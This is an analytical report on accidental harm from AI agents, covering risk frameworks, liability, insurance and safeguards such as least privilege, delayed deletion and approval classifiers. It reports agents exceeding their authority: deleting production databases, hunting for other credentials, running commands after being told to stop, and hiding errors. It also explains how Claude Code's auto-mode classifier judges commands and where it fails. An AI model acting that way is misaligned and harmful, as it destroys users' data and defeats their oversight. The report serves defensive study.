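OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security flaws, published a list in December 2025 of what it describes as the ten most critical security risks facing agents (OWASP, 2025). It credits more than 100 contributors. In the same month, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) proposed the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which includes a draft register of 46 risks, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May. The table shows the closest match for each of the eight categories in each of these three sources.

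| Category | OWASP | ARC Framework | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive change | Tool misuse, rogue agents | Unintended overwriting or deletion | Disruption to connected systems |
| Action outside the authorised scope | Identity and privilege abuse | Overly permissive roles, unauthorised transactions | Unauthorised actions |
| Data exposure | Leaked credentials, under identity and privilege abuse | Exposure through files, databases or memory | Data breaches |
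| Runaway cost or resource use | No entry of its own | Runaway behaviour, system overload | Only where an agent overwhelms other systems with requests |
| False reporting | Partly, under human-agent trust exploitation | Partly, under invented content | No type of its own |
| Cascading failure | Cascading failures | Cascading errors, feedback loops | Cascading or compounding effects |
| Harm to third parties | No entry of its own | Partly, under user safety | Partly, under biased or unfair actions |
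| Unclear responsibility | No entry of its own | Partly, under missing records of decisions | Guidance on dividing responsibility |

OWASP's list is the weakest of the three on accidents, as expected of a security list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names incidents for six of its ten entries. Five are attacks or security flaws, and the sixth is the deletion at Replit, which is filed under "rogue agents". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, that entry covers compromised or misaligned agents that "act maliciously while appearing legitimate". According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), it covers compromised agents that show misalignment or take "self-directed actions". Nobody had compromised Replit's agent, and there is no good evidence of malice. An engineer who used the label after a similar accident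 might look for an intruder or a hidden goal. The more useful discovery at Replit was that an agent developing an app had a connection to live data.

Other entries apply better to incidents that involve no attacker. In TechRepublic's summary, identity and privilege abuse includes agents that "unintentionally reuse" credentials, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. Fainstein's *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection* quotes a definition of cascading failure in which the first fault can be a model's hallucination. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. This resembles Grigorev's experience, although the entry's title refers to exploitation and his agent's bad plan did not depend on anyone exploiting him.

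The ARC Framework separates accidents from attacks most clearly. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can fail: the agent performs badly, somebody manipulates it, or one of its tools malfunctions. A company can leave out manipulation and still use most of the framework's risk register. However, the entry on deletion covers only deletions "without explicit user instruction or authorisation", which excludes Grigorev's case because he authorised the deletion. The closest entry to his case covers plans that overlook safety constraints a person would have noticed.

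Khoo and colleagues also show how to score the risks, using a hypothetical agent that builds web apps for people who can't program. They rate the deletion of a database 4 out of 5 for likelihood, citing Replit, but only 3 for impact, because the agent works in staging and nobody uses the app in production. But the PocketOS agent was also working in staging, so the lower score is safe only if the agent has no route from staging to production. A company would have to test that before relying on it.

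The method then drops any risk that scores below a minimum for either impact or likelihood, which can remove the accidents that matter most. Suppose the online shop requires at least 3 out of 5 on both scales. A $2 million accident with a 1% chance each year would score 5 for impact but perhaps 1 for likelihood, so the shop would drop it despite an expected cost of $20,000 a year. A $10,000 accident with a 20% chance each year might score 3 on both and stay on the list, with an expected cost of only $2,000 a year. A company that uses the method should keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

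The register is still a draft. Khoo and colleagues count 48 applicable risks in their web-app example, two more than the register contains, and acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically. None of the 46 entries deals specifically with a credential that stays valid after its task ends, though the one on overly permissive roles comes close.

IMDA categorises risks by the harm rather than the attack. Its five types are erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems, all of which it says can happen when an agent malfunctions. For unauthorised actions, the January version mentioned only approval required by company policies and standard procedures. The May version adds approval required by an "explicit human instruction". Lemkin's code freeze and Yue's order to wait were both instructions of this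 kind.

The May version also covers agents working against each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each does its job correctly, but the customer is promised a refund and doesn't get it. None of the five types covers an agent that misreports its work. This is a gap, because a false report can hide any of the other harms.

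Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the May version of the framework warns that staff may lose the skills to run critical processes by hand when agents malfunction or become unavailable. The eight categories leave out this danger, which would make most accidents last longer. Crane was able to help PocketOS's customers reconstruct their bookings by hand, which would have been much harder for a firm whose staff had never handled a booking without an agent.

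### Supervisors and insurers

Financial supervisors have mostly applied existing duties to agents. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, mishandle sensitive data and make decisions that are hard to trace. All of these can happen without an attacker. The report created no new legal duties, but it indicated what examiners might look at. A month earlier, the Monetary Authority of Singapore had consulted on proposed guidelines for AI risk in financial firms, which cover agents. The guidelines would have each firm keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess how much harm each system could do.

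Insurance is less settled because an agent accident can fall outside every policy an organisation holds. General liability insurance pays for injury to other people and damage to their property, but standard American wording doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property, so it usually wouldn't cover a deleted database. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add exclusions for generative AI drafted by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims arising from any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

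Cyber insurance looks more promising, but some policies pay only after an attack. Others also cover system failures, but these raise the same difficulty as the Basel types, because an insurer could argue that nothing failed when a server executed a valid command from the customer's own agent. A company should find out in writing whether its policy covers this case before it needs to make a claim.

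Some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by Lloyd's of London insurers that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. This kind of policy suits a gradual decline, such as a support agent whose answers get worse after an update. It may be less suited to a rare event such as a deleted database, because an agent that completes 9,999 jobs and destroys a database on the next could still have an excellent average.

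### Who should pay?

After an accident, the company that used the agent can usually make a reasonable case for blaming the agent's maker, the model's developer or the infrastructure provider, and each of them can usually make one for blaming the company.

The company chose to use the agent, gave it credentials and knows best what its own data is worth. But like Crane, it may not know what those credentials allow. The agent's maker decides when it stops to ask for approval. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the product built around a model greatly affected how often the model overstepped, which is strong evidence that makers can prevent a good deal of harm. Makers can reply that users turn the approval requests off.

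The model's developer has the most influence over which action the agent takes, and different models in the same product also behaved differently. But the developer doesn't know which customer has connected its model to which database. The infrastructure provider knows even less about the task, and customers would complain if it questioned every valid command. Still, it can delay deletions for all its customers, whichever agent or model they use, so Railway deserved a larger share of the blame than the commenters gave it.

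The dispute is simpler when one company fills several of these roles. Replit supplied both the agent and the hosting, so Lemkin had one company to complain to. PocketOS had to deal with Cursor and Railway separately, and Anthropic's model was also involved.

IMDA's January version describes these roles as a chain of model developers, system providers, tool providers, the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who use it. The May version separates companies that supply a platform for building agents from those that build the finished system. Railway is hard to place in this chain. It resembles a tool provider because agents can reach its service through a programming interface, but PocketOS had not set it up as a tool for the agent.

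IMDA says that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable. An injured customer therefore knows which company to approach, but it remains unclear how much that company can recover from its suppliers.

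Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. For a firm that pays $40 a month for a coding agent, the cap would be about $480, however much data the agent destroyed. IMDA advises organisations to settle security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a firm the size of PocketOS normally has to accept the supplier's standard contract. Its realistic options are to give the agent less access or choose another supplier.

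Court decisions on older kinds of automation offer some guidance. In the British Columbia case from 2024, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. An agent that made the same promise and also issued the ticket would presumably leave the airline in an even weaker legal position.

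A 2020 case in Singapore's Court of Appeal involved software closer to an agent that acts. A fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the deals, which the court held it had no right to do. To judge whether a mistake had made the deals invalid, the majority asked what the programmer had known and believed, because the programs had only done what he wrote them to do. This reasoning is hard to apply to an agent, since nobody programs its particular actions in advance. A court could look instead at what the user asked for or what the maker knew about how the agent tends to behave, and the two approaches might lead to opposite results.

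New European rules on defective products treat software as a product and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, and they exclude the loss of data used for professional purposes. A shop could therefore not claim if an agent destroyed its orders database, though someone who lost family photographs might be able to.

No court had to divide the loss at PocketOS. Most firms will probably settle such cases privately too, so clear precedents could take years to appear.

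Responsibility can also be unclear inside a company. IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and limit their access to data, product teams test and monitor them, security teams set basic protections, and users report problems. This division is sensible, but it doesn't assign anyone to remove old credentials or to test backups, a task that GitLab had also left unassigned in 2017.

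## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Most safeguards against agent accidents are as ordinary as removing old credentials and testing backups, dull jobs that companies easily neglect. Engineers built these safeguards to guard against faulty scripts and human error long before agents existed, and each one reduces a term of the loss formula. Because the four terms multiply, halving all of them cuts the expected loss to a sixteenth, so several modest safeguards can do more than one strict one.

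### Fewer harmful actions

Least privilege works because the server enforces it. When an agent sends a request with a token, the server checks what the token allows and rejects anything else, regardless of why the agent sent it. If the online shop's agent has a token that can only read orders and issue refunds of up to $50, a command to delete the orders table produces an error. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent fails halfway through legitimate work and somebody has to widen them, often in a hurry and by too much.

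With a short-lived credential, the agent gets a token at the start of a job, and the token stops working after, say, an hour. Railway offers something similar to agents that connect through its own integration server. According to Abdelwahab, the user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent can reach and keeps no token on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so his claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The arrangement also doesn't protect against an old token left in a forgotten file. Expiry can cause problems too if a token runs out in the middle of a long database change.

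Separate environments help only if their credentials are separate too. The shop could keep the staging key on the machine where the agent works and the production key somewhere else. It would then have to pay for a second set of servers and keep them similar to the first. A staging copy that differs too much from production is a poor test, as Summer Yue's small test inbox was.

A preview shows what a command would do before it runs. Terraform can print the resources it is about to create, change or destroy, and Railway's dashboard collects changes in a list that takes effect only when the user deploys it. How much a preview helps depends on how well its reader knows the system. Grigorev approved his agent's plan because he had lost track of what it covered. Software can also check some of a plan automatically, and a rule rejecting every plan that destroyed a database would have made Grigorev's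 misunderstanding harmless.

### Slower agents and quicker stops

A server with a rate limit refuses requests above a set number per minute. In the earlier example, an agent that took two actions a second had an expected loss of $90 over 15 minutes. A limit of ten state-changing actions a minute would reduce that to $7.50 without slowing the agent's reading. If something also stopped the agent within one minute instead of 15, the expected loss would fall to 50 cents.

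An automatic halt does not have to wait for a person. The shop might block all refunds once the day's total passes $2,000, or revoke the agent's token after three errors in a row. The halt must be able to block actions, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do. It should also run outside the agent, because Yue's agent carried on after she told it to stop.

Ordinary permission checks can't replace a halt, because they evaluate each request separately. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of a $4,800 transfer, which looks normal, and five in a row to the same destination, which look like fraud. Their proposed system tracks recent actions and can tighten an agent's limits or stop the agent, but it can't loosen the limits. They have written the software but haven't yet properly tested its performance.

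Some halts are false alarms. In the week after Christmas, $2,000 of refunds in a day may be normal, but a halt will make customers wait until somebody checks. Halting an agent can also do damage. If the shop stops an agent that is moving orders from one table to another, some orders may end up in both tables and others in neither. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore ask for "safe-halt" mechanisms designed for particular kinds of failure, and they note that agents often change the environment or hide errors when they can't finish a task.

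### Smaller losses

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system first. The shop could change the checkout timeout on one server in 20, watch the error rate for ten minutes and then continue. A wrong setting would then affect about 5% of customers instead of all of them. This works if faults show up quickly and the old and new versions can run side by side, unlike at Knight Capital, where a mixture of old and new code caused the accident.

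Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it later. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that its 48-hour delay now covers requests from programs, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. The data has to be stored for two more days. The delay only protects against deletion, so it doesn't help if an agent sets every price to zero. Somebody also has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. If an agent deletes an archive on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, it is too late to recover it this way.

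A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The shop could copy its database every night to an account with another provider, using a key that can add files but not remove them. It would then lose at most about a day of orders, compared with the three months that PocketOS nearly lost. Someone also has to restore a backup occasionally to check that it works.

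The table applies these safeguards to the PocketOS deletion.

| Safeguard | Term it reduces | Would it have broken the sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Token that can only change domains | Chance of harm | Yes. Railway's server would have refused to delete the volume |
| Short-lived token | Chance of harm | Yes, if the token had expired before the agent found it |
| No production credentials where the agent works | Chance of harm | Yes. The agent would have had nothing to use |
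| Previewed changes | Chance of harm | Only if Railway had required a preview for requests from programs and somebody had read it |
| Rate limit | Action rate | No. One request was enough |
| Automatic halt | Time to stop | No. The first harmful action did all the damage |
| Staged rollout | Loss per harmful action | No. There was only one disk |
| Delayed deletion | Loss per harmful action | Yes. Crane could have cancelled the deletion |
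| Backup under separate control | Loss per harmful action | No, but recent data would have survived within PocketOS's reach |

Railway's existing Guardrails feature wouldn't have helped, because its two policies restricted public web addresses and network connections, not deletion. The table would look very different for Knight Capital, where a working limit could have stopped the trading within a minute and delayed deletion would have been useless. A company therefore needs protection against both sudden and gradual accidents.

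### Why a rule in a prompt cannot enforce anything

The table leaves out the written rules that the PocketOS agent already had, since they did not stop it. The model receives a rule in a prompt as text, along with the task, the error messages and the rest of the working record, and produces an action that its training makes likely given all of that text. The rule makes some actions less likely, but unless someone has built a separate check, nothing compares the chosen action with the rule before it runs. A permission check on a server examines every request, so it works even if the model has misread or lost the rule.

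Crane writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing." He wants suppliers to enforce limits in their token systems and in the code that carries out destructive operations.

Giving agents written rules is still worthwhile, because a single rule prevented most of the overreach in Lim and Neo's read-only test. But one of the three models broke the rule in some sessions, and context compaction can delete a rule.

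A limit built into the agent's own software can fail too. Crane recounts that in the Cursor accident of December 2025, the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order but then ran more commands. A limit in the system that holds the data is safer because it also covers requests that bypass the agent's software.

Labels on tools have a similar weakness. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a supplier label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the standard warns against trusting these labels without trusting whoever wrote them.

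### Sixty proposals an hour

Many companies rely on a person to approve what an agent does. If the shop's agents propose 60 changes an hour and each takes two minutes to review properly, the work occupies two reviewers full time. If one of them takes a ten-minute phone call, five proposals pile up, and neither reviewer has spare time to clear them.

A little spare reviewing capacity doesn't help much. At 57 proposals an hour, the reviewers are busy 95% of the time. If proposals arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 18 minutes. Adding a third reviewer brings the average wait under a minute, even at 60 proposals an hour, but the shop then pays for three reviewers who are each idle a third of the time.

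Reviewers can also clear the queue by reading less of each proposal. At 30 seconds each, one person can finish all 60 in half an hour, and nobody notices that the reviews are less thorough until a bad change gets through.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about automated industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with relying on people to supervise automation. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and operators who seldom do the work lose the skill they need to take over. Bainbridge also noted that when a computer decides faster than a person can, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

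### What people approve in Claude Code

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, it replaced the real command in a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

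The testers had no project of their own at risk, so an engineer working on her employer's live database would probably do better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a second model that judges commands before they run. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their review after the classifier's would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

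Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works. Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other commands go through a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and only the commands it flags get a slower check that uses reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user for input. If no user is present, it ends the session.

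The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

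Auto mode is meant to block the kind of step that led to the deletion at PocketOS. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. But auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the results of commands, so it may fail to distinguish a staging disk from a production one.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. All the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and wants people to let it run longer.

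In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans. Despite the result with the testers, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Reviewing a major change is different from clicking through dozens of small prompts. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those users probably just wanted a different approach, but they had evidently read the plan. A company would probably get more from one careful review of a plan than from 50 quick approvals, as long as something then stops the agent from departing from it.

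### Undoing what an agent has done

If reviewers and classifiers both let some harmful actions through, a company needs a way to reverse them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four groups. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some, such as renaming a file, can be reversed exactly. Others can only be compensated for by a later action, such as refunding a wrong charge, that leads to an acceptable result without restoring the original state. The rest are impossible or impractical to undo.

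Changes to files are the easiest to reverse. The harness can take a snapshot, a saved copy of the agent's files, after each command and return to it later. Copying everything takes time, so newer systems copy less. *Planarian* (2026) replayed recorded agent jobs to measure the delay. On nine system administration tasks, its snapshots added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full copies. On 16 build and configuration tasks, they added less than 3%, compared with 59% for full copies. Delay is therefore no longer a good reason to skip snapshots, at least in an isolated environment. YoloFS, a file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), also keeps the changes it reverses, so an engineer can still examine what went wrong.

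Restoring a snapshot also removes any good work done since it was taken. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether software could undo one change and keep a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks because it necessarily removed the later change too. Saving only the values each change affected worked in all 300 tasks when the two changes affected different parts of the system, but in only 159 when both affected the same part. In the shop's orders database, customers change the same tables all day, so restoring last night's copy would remove today's orders along with the agent's mistake.

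Snapshots can't undo what an agent does outside its workspace. *AgentRewind* (2026) states that its rewind doesn't reverse network requests or calls to outside services. Even inside the workspace, the rewind doesn't restore empty directories or most file permissions.

For outside effects, database researchers in 1987 proposed the saga, a method that breaks a long job into small steps and gives each one a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first, in that order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. In SagaLLM, a model works out the compensating actions when it plans the job. In STRATUS, an "Undo Agent" keeps a list of executed actions and reverses a group of them if a severity measure shows they made things worse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a model to find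 each compensating action and its inputs, and the model can get these wrong too. For example, an agent that charged the wrong customer might then refund a different customer, which adds a second mistake and leaves the first uncorrected.

Another approach, from *Cordon* (2026), is to let an agent change local files freely but delay messages and other outside requests until a check has approved them. This works for an email that can wait ten minutes, but not if the agent needs the reply to continue.

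*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that sending an email can't be undone, and proposes requiring explicit permission for any action whose effects can't be offset by a later one. It also warns that undoing one agent's work gets harder when other agents are changing the same system.

An agent may also make the same payment twice. If the connection fails after the bank has taken the payment but before the agent receives confirmation, the agent doesn't know whether to pay again. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 test workflows that includes payments and messaging, builds its main experiment around faults at this point. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank ignores a repeat. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, warns of the same duplication when an agent restarts and replays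 its earlier actions. Only 27 of those works offered any rollback mechanism.

Agents' recovery features have performed poorly outside the laboratory. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 128 public reports of people using these features in real work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved point in one of 27. None of the coding tools offered a way to compensate for outside effects. Research systems designed to do so had been tested on benchmarks, but there were no reports of real use. The true success rate is probably higher than these figures suggest, because people are more likely to write about a recovery that failed, but a company should still test an undo function on a realistic failure before relying on it.

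### Amazon's ninety days

Amazon reportedly slowed down changes to its systems after its retail outages in March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* summarises the reports, which take most of their details from internal documents that journalists obtained. For 90 days, engineers changing about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments, had to obtain extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. The magazine also gives reported losses of 120,000 orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March.

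NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the rules would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important retail systems. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a weekly meeting, and only the first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

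Amazon has confirmed much less. It agreed that the weekly meeting had reviewed the outages, but called this routine. It also said it had updated its internal guidance and that its systems had allowed one team's error to have "broader impact than it should have". It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

These statements neither confirm nor deny the 90-day rules. They are compatible with the reports of the reset, because a rule for every change to 335 systems isn't a rule about AI, but they conflict with the report about senior approval. A general rule is probably safer anyway. A bad change does the same damage whoever or whatever wrote it, and engineers who face extra checks only when they use AI have a reason not to mention it.

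Even if outages fell during the 90 days, it would be hard to tell how many bad changes the extra approvals had caught. Engineers who have to do more paperwork for each change will probably make fewer changes, which reduces outages by itself.

### When a safeguard is worth its price

If a reviewer costs the shop $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2. In the earlier example, each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 of harm, an expected loss of five cents. Reviewing every action would cost 40 times as much as the harm it could prevent. But a change to the live database with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss has an expected loss of $50. Reviewing that change is worth $2 even if the reviewer is no better than Anthropic's testers, because catching 13.6% of such losses saves $6.80 on average.

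Delayed deletion and separate backups cost little more than storage, and they work whether or not anyone is watching. Restricting what an agent can reach takes more work. Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can run commands, as safe but demanding, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

People also switch off safeguards that annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. A strict safeguard may therefore protect a company less than a weaker one if people often bypass the strict one and leave the weaker one on.

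Anthropic reports that teams and companies using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Part of this difference may be because the most active teams adopted it first, and more changes don't always mean more useful work. But the figure gives a rough idea of how much constant prompts may slow work down.

An agent with read-only access to production cannot directly damage anything there. It also cannot restart the payment service overnight, which may be why a company wanted an agent. For many other jobs, the restriction matters less. OpenAI's agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at launching them, so a company that limits its agents to monitoring and proposing changes may be giving up the work they do worst.
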